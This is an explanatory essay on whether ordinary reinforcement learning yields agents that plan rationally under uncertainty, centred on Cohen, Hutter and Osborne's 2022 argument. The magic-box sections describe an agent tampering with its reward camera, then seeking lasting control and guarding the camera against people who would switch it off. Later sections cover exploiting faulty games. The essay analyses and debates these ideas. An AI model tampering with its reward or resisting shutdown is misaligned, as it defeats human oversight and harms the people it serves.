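# Does ordinary reinforcement learning produce agents that plan rationally under uncertainty?

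## What it means to plan rationally under uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent acts in an environment, which returns observations and rewards. Rewards are numbers that measure how well things are going. The agent has to find good actions by trial and error, without being shown the correct ones, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts it so that it collects more reward. This approach has produced programs that beat people at chess and Go, and developers now also use it on language models, for instance to improve their mathematics.

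Some researchers expect that, as training methods improve, reinforcement learning agents will behave like sensible experimenters. In an unfamiliar environment, they would form hypotheses about what brings reward, test the ones worth testing, and use the results to plan. Other researchers see no guarantee of this in ordinary training, so they build the behaviour into the training objective. It is hard to judge between these views without a clear definition of "sensible". Decision theory gives a fairly exact one, which a very small example can illustrate.

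### Known and unknown environments

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything it has observed so far. The return is the total reward it collects over the horizon, which is the number of future steps that count. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. At each step the shop shows a customer a product, and the customer adds something to the basket, keeps looking, or checks out. The reward is the profit the shop earns at checkout. The policy is the shop's rule for what to show next, and the horizon is the length of the visit.

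If the shop already knows how likely each kind of customer is to respond to each product, it can calculate the best policy without learning anything more about its customers, though the calculation may be enormous. If the shop does not know these probabilities, it has to learn them from the same people it is trying to sell to. Each suggestion then brings in some profit and also provides information that may improve later suggestions.

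Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, made the same distinction in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He had set out the case for expecting sensible experimenters in a 2022 article with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. In the interview, he said that a program such as AlphaGo has the rules of Go from the start and only needs to work out how to play well. He would rather call this "optimal control" than reinforcement learning, though with some hesitation, because the opponent's moves aren't known in advance. Cohen said, "I don't have a program for the real world," so an agent acting there doesn't start with the equivalent of the rules of Go.

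The subject also began with the unknown case. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to patients, one after another, to cure the most people. Giving a patient the treatment that looks worse may leave that patient worse off, but the doctor may also learn from it that the ranking was wrong. The problem turned out to be hard, and the statistician Peter Whittle recalled that it exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War.

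### A safe option and an unknown one

An agent that plans rationally under uncertainty starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the environments it might be in before it has observed anything. After each observation, it updates these probabilities to form a posterior. It then follows the plan with the highest expected return, averaged over the environments it might be in. This expected return takes into account what the agent will learn along the way and how it will use that knowledge. The policy with the highest expected return under a stated prior is the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior.

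Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of $T$ rounds. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown option gives either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the first possibility. Trying the unknown option once reveals which is true. Its expected reward is 0.4 per round, so an agent that compared only expected rewards for a single round would always choose the safe option and collect $0.5T$ in total.

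Now consider the plan of trying the unknown option once and then keeping whichever option is better. The first round brings 0.4 on average. In each of the remaining $T-1$ rounds the agent gets 1 with probability 0.4, because the unknown option turned out to be good, and 0.5 with probability 0.6, because it went back to the safe one. That averages 0.7, and the total is

$$0.4 + 0.7(T-1) = 0.7T - 0.3.$$

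Testing has an expected return of 6.7 over ten rounds, compared with 5 for staying safe. Over one round, testing has an expected return of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for staying safe, so a rational agent with a one-round horizon does not test.

| Rounds | Stay safe | Try once, keep the better | Always take the unknown option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
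| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |

The last column shows that an agent that picks the unknown option and then sticks with it whatever happens does worse than one that never tries it. Trying the option helps only if the outcome changes what the agent does next. An agent tests hypotheses, in the sense relevant here, when it acts so that the outcome discriminates between possible environments and then changes its later actions based on that outcome.

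The value of information is the increase in expected return that comes from making better choices after an observation. In the ten-round game, the observation raises expected return from 0.5 to 0.7 in each of the nine remaining rounds, a total gain of 1.8. To make the observation, the agent gives up 0.1 in the first round. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise describes how collecting information can mean sacrificing more immediate return.

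An agent that knew in advance what the unknown option was worth would average $0.7T$, or 7 over ten rounds. Even the best learner averages 0.3 less, because it wastes a try when the option turns out to be worthless. More generally, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that a Bayes-optimal policy usually earns less than the best policy for the true environment, because it may need extra actions to identify that environment.

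How much testing is rational depends heavily on the prior. If the unknown option has probability $p$ of being good, instead of 0.4, testing it is worthwhile exactly when $p(T+1) > 1$. Over ten rounds, the agent should try the option if its chance of being good is above one in eleven. At a chance of 5%, the expected total reward is about 4.8 with testing and 5 without, so the agent should never try it. On Hear This Idea, Cohen described an extreme case in which the agent considers one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and only the next five rewards matter, so testing would be a waste. At odds like that, the formula above would require a horizon of about a billion rounds for testing to be worthwhile.

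Many reinforcement learning systems use a discount factor below 1 instead of a sharp horizon. They multiply each reward by this factor once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that discounting pushes an agent towards short-term reward, even where giving up some of that reward to explore might lead to something better. If the safe-or-unknown game went on forever, testing would be worthwhile only with a discount factor above one third.

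Outside toy examples, one try seldom settles whether an option is good. Suppose an unknown option has a 0.4 probability of being good, and that a good option gives a reward of 1 in 80% of rounds while a bad one does so in 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. The probability that the option is good rises to about 0.73 after one reward, or falls to about 0.14 after one failure. Either way, the agent is still unsure and must decide again whether another try is worth the reward it might give up.

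### The general form, and why nobody computes it exactly

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, and the rewards. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a construction that it credits to Duff (2002), the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which turns learning itself into a planning problem. The trick is to treat the agent's posterior as part of its situation. Besides the state $s$ of the environment there is now $\phi$, which records what the agent believes about how the environment works. The best achievable value satisfies

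$$V(s,\phi) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,\phi,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\phi,a)\, V(s',\phi') \Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward the agent expects from action $a$ given its beliefs, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state, and $\phi'$ is the posterior after seeing it. There is no separate bonus for curiosity anywhere in the equation. An informative action scores well because it leads to a $\phi'$ from which the agent can choose better, and this already raises $V(s',\phi')$.

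The equation can be solved on paper in a minute when there are two options and one decisive try, but larger problems quickly become impractical to solve exactly. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that if any state can follow any other, the number of situations a planner must consider grows as the number of states raised to the power of the horizon. Five states and ten steps already give nearly ten million. Practical methods therefore approximate the solution. Some draw one environment at random from the posterior and act as if it were the true one. Others look only one step ahead and score each action by adding its expected return to an estimate of the value of the information it would provide. The 2012 sample-based search simulates possible futures and matches the Bayes-optimal policy only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

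No trained agent of realistic size will be exactly Bayes-optimal, so saying that one "plans rationally" has to mean that it comes close. One natural measure of how close is how much less return it gets than a Bayes-optimal agent would.

### Acting like a planner without containing one

The best policy in the ten-round game is a simple rule. The agent tries the unknown option first, then stays with it if it gives a reward and switches permanently to the safe option if it doesn't. An agent that followed this rule would be Bayes-optimal in that game, even though it would not represent probabilities or compare plans.

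*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and its outward behaviour does not settle the question. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search. A person did the searching earlier, when designing the cap.

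An agent following the card and a planner behave differently when the game changes. If the game is cut to a single round, the agent following the card still tests, at a penalty of 0.1, while the planner works out that testing is no longer worthwhile. Good behaviour in one familiar game is therefore weak evidence of planning. The evidence is stronger if the agent also behaves well across many altered games, including kinds absent from training, though someone could in principle write a card for every game on any finite list.

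An internal planner can originate in two ways. Programmers can build it in, and Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, an agent designed to estimate returns by searching over future steps. They add that a network with enough capacity might arrive at a similar algorithm through training alone. Learned planning is the second case, in which the trained network evaluates future sequences of actions although nobody programmed a planning procedure.

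The claim that ordinary training leads to rational planning is primarily about behaviour. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that advanced agents will, somewhere in their computation, have to "do things that look like hypothesis testing", which does not specify the mechanism. Evidence for learned planning would support him, but he could also be right if agents contain nothing a programmer would recognise as a planner.

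### Rational agents do not always explore

A rational agent does not always explore, though the phrase "forms hypotheses and tests them" can suggest curiosity. The one-round agent above is perfectly rational and never tries anything new. The same is true of the agent that gives the unknown option a 5% chance and has ten rounds to play. An observer who saw either agent ignore the unknown option would need to know its prior and its horizon before concluding that it reasons badly.

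An agent can also explore without planning rationally. Thompson sampling, for example, draws one environment from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. In the safe-or-unknown game, it tries the unknown option with probability 0.4 in each round until it has tried it once. Over ten rounds it earns about 6.4 on average, close to the best possible 6.7. In a one-round game it still tries the option with probability 0.4, where a rational agent would refuse. It explores because of a random draw that takes no account of how many rounds remain. An agent that chooses at random in one round out of ten is cruder still, since it keeps trying the unknown option long after learning that it is worthless.

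That crude kind of random exploration is common during training. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional reinforcement learning as a process in which the agent explores through added noise during training, then switches to pure exploitation once deployed. Since this exploration is part of the training process, we can't infer from it whether the finished policy will run its own test when it meets something unfamiliar and use the result.

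### What the two sides expect

Cohen claims that "normal progress in reinforcement learning seems likely to produce" an agent that plans rationally under uncertainty, unless someone makes a special attempt to prevent it. He does not think this has to happen, and he has designed an agent that is an exception. He agreed that he had to construct it on purpose, but thought it too bold to say that nobody would ever arrive at such a design by accident. He also accepted that developers could either program the planning explicitly or "stumble through policy space" until training found it.

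Zhang and colleagues ask why a language model that learns to reason by reinforcement learning should ever try an approach, notice that it fails, and go back. They argue that conventional training doesn't guarantee this behaviour, because a policy can score perfectly by memorising the training answers. They also prove that if a policy depends only on the current state, and the environment is fully known, there is an optimal policy that never backtracks. In their example, there are four equally likely candidate answers, exactly one of which earns a reward of 1. A fixed policy gets the reward a quarter of the time, while a policy that rules out wrong answers as it tries them always gets it eventually. They propose training instead on an objective that averages over possible environments according to an explicit posterior.

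"Special design" means opposite things in the two accounts. For Cohen, it is anything that prevents rational planning. The agent in his own example judges each plan by how it would do in the worst of the environments the agent still finds credible, whereas a rational planner would take the average. Myopic agents, built to maximise reward over a very short horizon, are a less clear case, because they can be perfectly rational and just have little use for tests. For Zhang and colleagues, special design is what makes an agent plan rationally, such as a posterior that the programmer maintains or an objective that rewards adapting to new evidence.

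Many engineering choices fall between these, and either side could claim them. Memory is the clearest example. In the safe-or-unknown game, a policy that cannot take earlier rounds into account earns at most $0.5T$, no matter how long it is trained, because it can never act on what a test showed. A language model takes in the preceding text at every step, but most developers would not consider this a feature added for hypothesis testing. Much also depends on whether the agent still sees its reward after training, because trying the unknown option is useless if the agent never learns whether that option gave a reward. Cohen assumes that capable agents will continue to receive this evidence, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat reward as unavailable after training.

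The variety of the training environments may matter most. If the unknown option gives a reward in every training game, training will produce a policy that takes it, and there is no reason to expect that policy to switch back in a new game where the option gives none. If the option gives a reward in 40% of the training games and the agent can't tell beforehand which ones, the policy with the highest average return is to try it once and then keep the better option. The mix of training games acts as a prior, so nobody has to write one down.

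Suppose an agent can use its past observations, keeps receiving evidence about its reward, has a horizon long enough to benefit from testing, and trains across varied environments. If its developers only get better at finding policies with high return, will the policy they find act nearly Bayes-optimally in new environments? Cohen's side expects that it will by default, while the other side expects it only where designers have built the behaviour in. Both positions are milder in print, where the claims are "likely" and "not guaranteed", which can both be true. It is still unclear how close ordinary training gets to this behaviour, and how much of the result depends on conditions that somebody had to choose.

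## The argument that long-run success requires forming and testing hypotheses

The expectation that ordinary training will produce agents that experiment sensibly comes from an argument about the dangers of advanced agents. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that has to learn its goal from feedback while planning in an unfamiliar environment will, if capable enough, end up interfering with that feedback. The first two of their six assumptions bear directly on rational planning. They assume that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, and that it sensibly weighs the costs and benefits of learning more when it acts.

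In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen explains that by "sufficiently advanced" he means an AI capable of taking over the world if it wanted to. He does not expect merely human-level AI to qualify. He told Hear This Idea that such agents could plausibly take another 80 years to arrive, although he thought that unlikely. The assumptions therefore describe agents that are already extremely good at getting reward, and we can't infer from them how much of this behaviour to expect from earlier systems.

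### The six assumptions and Cohen's confidence in them

Cohen wrote the essay for a prize competition on AI risk. In it, he imagined a future in which at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid any of his six assumptions, and he estimated the chance that each assumption would fail for at least a certain share of those agents. He deliberately made these estimates more favourable to human survival than his real beliefs.

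| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Chance Cohen allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person | 5% or more | 10% |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty | 40% or more | 40% |
| 3. It has no strong prior bias towards the source of reward that people intended | 35% or more | 25% |
| 4. It can run experiments cheaply | 30% or more | 30% |
| 5. Some available course of action would give it control over its reward | 10% or more | 15% |
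| 6. It can beat weaker opponents where winning is possible | 1% or more | 5% |

The rows are hard to compare because the shares differ from row to row. But Cohen also gives a 10% chance that rational planning fails for at least 80% of the agents, and the same chance that human-level hypothesis formation fails for just 5% of them. He is much surer that very capable agents will have good ideas about their environment than that they will correctly weigh the value of checking those ideas.

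### Why a capable agent would need hypotheses

The 2022 article supports the hypothesis assumption with an example, repeated in Cohen's essay, of an agent talking to a depressed patient. A human therapist forms ideas about what is causing the depression and what might relieve it. According to the article, it is hard to imagine an agent outperforming the therapist unless it forms such ideas at least as well.

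The example supports the claim that success requires testing hypotheses more strongly than it supports the "at least as well as a person" part of the assumption. A system trained on millions of conversations might outperform a therapist by matching each new patient to similar past ones, even if its ideas about causes were cruder than the therapist's. But it would still have to ask questions and adjust its advice to the answers, which is hypothesis testing in the behavioural sense.

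The therapist's hypotheses are also about the patient, whereas the argument about feedback needs an agent that forms hypotheses about where its own reward comes from. In the discussion that followed his essay, Cohen clarified that the assumption covers both. The assumption is that the agent "will do" this, not just that it could, and the environment's dynamics include how it produces reward. He regretted that the original wording did not make this clear.

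An agent that could form hypotheses about the origin of its reward may not do so. A chess champion could form hypotheses about how the organisers transfer the prize money, but may never think about it during a match. To show that an agent will form such hypotheses, Cohen needs a kind of task in which an agent that ignores the origin of its reward does badly.

### A new video game every fifty plays

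He proposes a task in which the agent plays a series of different video games, each 50 times before moving on to the next. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to form hypotheses about what might bring reward and test them. It can then spend the remaining plays collecting reward.

A simple example shows how much forming and testing hypotheses can help. Suppose each game has five possible goals, such as collecting coins or reaching an exit. Only one counts as a win, and each is equally likely to be that one. The agent can pursue one goal per play and finds out afterward whether it won.

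| What the agent does | Average wins in 50 plays |
|---|---|
| Pursues the same goal every time | 10 |
| Picks goals at random until it wins, then repeats the winner | about 46 |
| Tries all five goals once, then keeps the winner | 46 |
| Rules out each goal that fails and keeps the first winner | 48 |

A policy that never tests wins 10 times, because it has a one-in-five chance of having the right goal and never learns whether it does. Every policy that tests wins more than four times as often. If training produces policies that do well across these games, they will almost certainly test in some way.

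How well they test is less certain. The agent that picks goals at random doesn't remember which ones have failed, yet it gets within two wins of the best possible policy. Returns in these games therefore differ much more between agents that test and agents that don't than between crude testers and nearly Bayes-optimal ones. A modest improvement in training could get an agent from 10 wins to 46, but to get it from 46 to 48, the training procedure has to detect a difference in return of about 4%.

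The quality of the hypotheses matters more when there are many possibilities. With a thousand equally likely goals, an agent that tries them one after another averages about 1.3 wins in 50 plays, because it usually runs out of plays before it finds the right goal. If an agent can tell from how the game looks that only five goals are plausible, and the right one is among them, it averages 48 wins. This is a better argument for good hypothesis formation than the therapist example, because here an agent with poor hypotheses fails even if it tests them perfectly.

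Cohen accepts that an agent can get many of those ideas from experience. The host of Hear This Idea said that a shiny, round, yellow object in a game is probably a coin. Cohen agreed that an agent familiar with games would sometimes find one hypothesis so much better than the rest that it had little to test. But he expects that some uncertainty will usually remain, and that difficult and economically valuable work will often require an agent to learn what brings reward as it works. The host gave the example of a chatbot assistant, which would probably earn better ratings if it asked what the user wanted before starting.

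### Where fixed habits are enough

Testing helps in the video games because the goals change and the agent can't tell beforehand which goal applies. Both conditions can fail. Suppose the same goal counts in 99% of games and the other four share the remaining 1%. An agent that always pursues the usual goal averages 49.5 wins. One that starts with the usual goal and tries the others if it fails averages about 49.98. The first agent loses less than 1% of the available return. Detecting this difference would take many training games, and training might easily produce the fixed habit instead.

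Cohen concedes the point for narrow tasks. He told Hear This Idea that for some, "you could probably come up with a policy that does that task well" without reasoning on the spot about what it should be doing. In his essay, he says an agent trying only to win at chess could collect reward at a superhuman level without trying to collect reward. He denies that this carries over to AI that acts generally in the world, where situations change and the agent has to learn new things to do as they come up.

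Training on many games does not guarantee the relevant kind of variety. OpenAI described an agent that kept going in circles in a racing game instead of finishing the race. One remedy OpenAI suggested was to train the agent on many similar games first, so that it would infer a "common sense" goal. Because those games typically reward finishing the race, the agent might prioritize finishing over the peculiarities of this game's reward. OpenAI also warned that this extrapolation to a new game could itself be faulty.

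An agent trained on enough racing games might start a new one with a strong belief that it should finish the race, and pay little attention to the score. This would be an odd result for Cohen's argument, though the belief could be rational if past games justified it. The agent would still lose in a game that rewarded something else, unless it revised its belief when scores were lower than expected. To produce an agent that tests what the reward depends on, training has to include games where the obvious goal is wrong.

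Cohen argues that the habit of testing would spread. He asks why an agent would deliberately work out how to get reward only in settings like the video games. Once it has found that this strategy works when it needs to master something quickly, it should at least consider the strategy elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

This step is weaker than the one before it. A policy that doesn't test hypotheses loses most of its return in the changing games, but testing adds nothing in a familiar task that the agent already does perfectly, and is a disadvantage if the tests take time. Training could therefore produce an agent that experiments in unfamiliar situations and relies on habit in familiar ones. A Bayes-optimal agent would often do the same, so this behavior isn't evidence of irrationality. It is a failure only when a situation that looks familiar has changed and the agent doesn't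 notice.

### The magic box

Cohen and his co-authors use the example of a magic box, described for a general audience in The Conversation, to show what happens when a rational agent tests hypotheses about reward. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the world is. A camera films the display, and software reads the number in the picture and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the example sets aside the question of how anyone could measure how good the world is.

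The agent now has two explanations of its past rewards. The reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. Cohen calls the first explanation the distal model, because the box is farther from the agent's computation, and the second the proximal model. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two explanations fit every past reward equally well.

The agent can use a piece of paper to test the box explanation against the camera explanation. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera, the box explanation predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera explanation predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, which was impossible under the box explanation, so Bayes' rule reduces that explanation's probability to zero. An agent trying to maximise its future reward should now try to control what the camera records,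 and the state of the world matters only as far as it affects the recording.

No experiment of this kind could have favoured the box over the camera, because the reward really does reach the agent through the camera. The same reasoning would apply if the agent considered the number sent along a wire or the one stored in the computer's memory. In their abstract, Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to tell a message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

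### When the experiment is worth running

Even a perfectly rational agent will hold up the paper only if it expects to gain by doing so. Imagine that the box is stuck at 0.6 and that preparing a sheet with the number 1 on it takes one round, in which the agent earns nothing. The agent has $T$ rounds in total and gives probability $p$ to the camera explanation. If that explanation is right, the sheet raises the reward in each of the remaining $T-1$ rounds by 0.4. If the box explanation is right, the reward stays at 0.6. Holding up the sheet is worthwhile when

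$$0.4\,p\,(T-1) > 0.6, \quad\text{or}\quad p\,(T-1) > 1.5.$$

A long horizon makes the experiment worthwhile even for an agent that thinks the camera explanation is very unlikely. With about a thousand rounds ahead, a probability of 0.15% is enough, but with only two rounds, no probability is high enough, since $p$ can't exceed 1.

This result depends on two of the conditions in the table. First, the agent must lose little by running the experiment. Cohen expects this because a brilliant agent can usually think of such an experiment. Second, the agent must start without an overwhelming preference for the box. In The Conversation, the authors describe this as having no "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world. Researchers usually call a built-in preference for some explanations over others an inductive bias.

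Cohen gives chess as a case where the bias would be strong enough to stop the agent from testing. A chess agent could explain its reward as coming from winning. It could also suppose that a computer on some planet simulates chess games, and that the reward comes when this computer registers a win. Cohen considers the second explanation so much more complicated that a rational agent would spend no time on it. It would also be hard to test by making chess moves.

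But an agent that works with computers and cameras every day already needs a detailed model of how such equipment behaves, so the idea that its reward depends on a camera adds very little complexity to that model. Cohen therefore expects the protective bias to weaken as agents take on more general work.

One of the hosts of Hear This Idea asked whether people could strengthen the bias by putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that they would need some way to send the mark, perhaps a button. The agent could then adopt the explanation that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody has pressed the button. This makes the camera explanation slightly more complicated, while the box explanation stays the same. Cohen said that enough steps like this might make the camera explanation so complicated that the agent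 never considers it, and that he would like people to find out whether that is feasible.

The rest of the 2022 argument is about what happens after the test. People would soon switch off an agent that visibly tampered with its reward, so small-scale tampering is a poor long-run plan. Cohen expects the agent to look for a way to gain lasting control, and then to use as much energy as it can to protect the camera from accidents and from people. Whether it succeeds depends on its abilities and on how strong its opponents are.

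The magic box example shows what an agent would do if it considered both explanations, cared about its reward over a long horizon, and planned well. The example assumes these traits, so it gives no independent reason to believe that training produces such agents. In particular, it assumes that the agent aims to maximise reward, which is the part of the argument other researchers have disputed most.

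### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI safety researchers, argue that reward shapes an agent without becoming the agent's goal. Turner's argument is about methods that directly adjust a network's policy after it receives reward. A reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. This adjustment doesn't require the network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

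Turner gives the example of an agent that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a button to reward it each time. Before each reward, the agent was mostly processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens whatever in the network leads to tidying up. Suppose the agent later becomes clever enough to understand the button. It can then predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button.

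He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it in training. If every reward came with rubbish in a bin, training selected just as strongly for binned rubbish. He makes a similar point about evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making that their aim. On this view, selecting agents that get a lot of reward does not imply that they want reward, although it doesn't rule that out.

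Turner expects capable agents to care about reward somewhat, as a secondary matter. In 2025, he acknowledged overlooking that language models may already be able to think about reward when the first rewards arrive, because they learn from human text before any reinforcement learning begins. Training may then strengthen those thoughts. He thinks experiments have to settle the question.

Cohen's simplest reply is that it would be strange for an agent to collect reward far better than any person, across all sorts of tasks, without trying to. He supports this with the video games. When he described them to his critics on Twitter, they answered that an agent could handle a new game as people do, by starting with a rough idea of what success looks like in games and revising it for that game. Cohen thinks this concedes his point, because an agent that revises its idea of success according to the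 rewards it sees, and then pursues success, behaves the same as one that tries to work out where reward comes from and pursues that.

He also thinks the disagreement is partly about words. He would say that a chess agent believes reward comes from winning, while someone else would say that it simply wants to win. He prefers his description because it highlights the strong inductive bias that keeps such an agent from considering other sources of reward.

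Another of Cohen's replies is less successful. He argued that his critics were relying on the example of people, who learn partly from reward signals in the brain but don't devote their lives to maximising them. He took the critics to be assuming that people learn only by reinforcement, and he cited innate instincts such as sexual attraction as proof that they don't. But as a commenter on the essay pointed out, Turner and Pope's account also includes innate reward circuits and learning by prediction. Cohen is right that people are a poor model of a pure reinforcement learner, which weakens any argument from human behaviour but doesn't affect the example of the rubbish and the bin.

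### The monk and the honest player

The same commenter accepted that advanced agents would form hypotheses at least as well as people, but denied that this settles what they want. The commenter gave the example of a monk who can work out that narcotics would feel better than any meditation he has experienced, and that taking them would change his goals. The monk has a good hypothesis about where intense reward comes from, but he does not act on it because he does not want to become someone who lives for the drug.

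Cohen answered that predicting what an agent will do doesn't require knowing its deepest motives. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, he would probably end up in prison, whatever his reasons for going. Similarly, an agent that updates its idea of success from the rewards it sees, and then pursues success, is deliberately optimising reward. Cohen thinks the assumptions hold whether the agent does this because it loves games or because it is competitive.

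The Snowden comparison works if the agent is pursuing reward for some further reason, but the monk isn't doing that. He has formed the hypothesis about reward and could easily test it, but chooses not to. The commenter then gives a clearer example, a video game player who studies the score closely, uses it to learn how the game works, and tries hard to raise it, but has no interest in getting a high score by cheating. In ordinary play, nobody could tell this player from someone who cares only about the score, but the two would behave differently if they found a way to edit it.

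Cohen argues that an agent playing a new game needs a physical signal of how it is doing, and that it can interfere with that signal. On the podcast Hear This Idea, he discussed an agent that learns to play Mario by watching the score on the screen. If the agent is sure that only the score matters, it will try to interfere with its view of the score. If it isn't sure, it will test whether it should pursue the score itself or the things that normally raise it.

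An honest player could also treat the signal as evidence only while the signal is working properly. A doctor uses a thermometer to learn about a patient's fever, but she would ignore the reading if she knew the patient had held the thermometer against a lamp, because it would no longer reflect the patient's temperature. An agent could likewise use its score to learn which goal the game rewards, and disregard any score it had produced by tampering.

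In Cohen's terms, an agent like this has a very strong inductive bias towards the distal model. It still believes that the real game is what counts, even after it has seen a faked score bring reward. Cohen accepts that such an agent is possible but doubts that one would arise without a large push. Turner's account implies that training itself may provide the push, if the agent comes to care about the game before it has a chance to cheat.

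### What would settle the disagreement

The result of training depends heavily on whether the agent can cheat during it. Suppose one of the 50-play games has a fault that gives 10 points per play to any agent that exploits it, while an honest win gives 1. An agent that exploits the fault for 40 plays collects 400 points, while the best honest player averages 48. If such faults are common in training and nobody corrects the rewards, training will strongly favour the exploiting policy, and better search will find it sooner. If training contains no such faults, a policy that would exploit them and one that wouldn't both average 48, so the rewards favour neither.

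Some of Turner's critics similarly argued that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, because rewards seldom match the intended task perfectly. They said the match would have to be extremely close in practice for training to produce an agent that cares only about the task. One reply was that the order of events matters. If reward and task agree closely in the agent's early experience, it may come to care about the task, and by the time it can find cases where the two differ, it may also be able to avoid them.

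The answer depends on how often reward and task diverge in training, whether the agent tries the actions where they diverge, and what it already understands when it does. Neither side can settle the question by reasoning about what reward is for. These factors can differ between training methods, and Turner's original argument covered only one family of methods, so there may be no single answer for all agents trained by reinforcement.

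### Testing hypotheses without pursuing reward

The dispute leaves the connection between long-run success and hypothesis testing largely intact, because the value of information doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to maximise. If the doctor in Thompson's problem counts cured patients instead of reward, the calculation of when to try the less promising treatment stays the same. She tests treatments because she wants to cure people, and her fee may be the same whichever one she picks.

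The honest player also needs to find out which of the five goals counts in each new game, and its best method is to rule out each goal that fails and keep the first one that wins. An agent that wants the score for its own sake would use the same method. Turner and Pope could therefore be right about what agents want while Cohen is right that successful agents test hypotheses.

The two questions arise again in defining success. Another commenter on Cohen's essay doubted that every successful policy aims at reward. Cohen asked why competent play across sufficiently varied games shouldn't be described as aiming for future reward. The commenter answered that, by Cohen's own argument, a capable reward maximiser would tamper with its score instead of playing the games well, so playing well can't be the same as maximising reward. The commenter seems to have meant by playing well doing what the game's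 designer intended, while Cohen meant collecting the reward the agent actually receives, which amounts to the same thing in a game without faults.

The honest player gives up more than 350 points of return in the faulty game, but it has not reasoned badly. It may have hypothesized that the fault exists, correctly estimated how many points exploiting it would add, and chosen not to exploit it. If training produces agents like this, they could come close to Bayes-optimal return in every game without a fault and fall far below it in games that have one, while testing their hypotheses equally well in both.

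## What has been proved about agents that succeed across many environments

The examples of the therapist and the changing video games suggest that an agent has to test hypotheses to do well in unfamiliar situations. Several theorems make parts of this idea precise. The most useful one takes only a few lines to derive. It assumes only that a policy has the highest average return over some mix of environments, and nothing about beliefs or planning.

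### The best average policy acts as if it used Bayes' rule

Suppose a developer trains an agent on 100 mazes. The exit is on the left in 60 of them and on the right in 40, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct side. Before the agent chooses, a tone sounds in 12 of the left-exit mazes and 32 of the right-exit mazes.

Counting is enough to find the best policy. The agent hears the tone in 44 mazes, and the exit is on the right in 32 of them. It hears nothing in the other 56, and the exit is on the left in 48 of them. The best policy therefore goes right after a tone and left otherwise, which succeeds in 80 mazes, compared with 60 for always going left.

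A Bayesian agent would choose the same way. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.4 for a right exit and knows that the tone sounds in 80% of right-exit mazes and 20% of left-exit ones. Hearing the tone then raises the probability of a right exit to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, the same fraction as 32 mazes out of 44. The best policy acts as if it had made this calculation, even if it is only the rule "right after a tone, otherwise left".

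The general case works the same way. Let $w_\nu$ be the weight of environment $\nu$, such as its share of the training mix. Let $h$ be a history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far. Write $\nu(h)$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the observations and rewards in $h$ when the agent takes the actions in $h$, and $\pi(h)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ takes those actions given those observations. Finally, let $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ be the reward the agent can expect from then on. The part of the average return that the agent collects after $h$ is

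$$\pi(h)\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h)\,V_\nu^\pi(h).$$

The factor $\pi(h)$ can stand outside the sum because the agent chooses its actions from the history alone and never sees directly which environment it is in. Bayes' rule gives the posterior $w(\nu\mid h) = w_\nu\,\nu(h)/m(h)$, where $m(h)$ is the sum of $w_\rho\,\rho(h)$ over all environments $\rho$. Substituting this into the expression gives

$$\pi(h)\,m(h)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,V_\nu^\pi(h).$$

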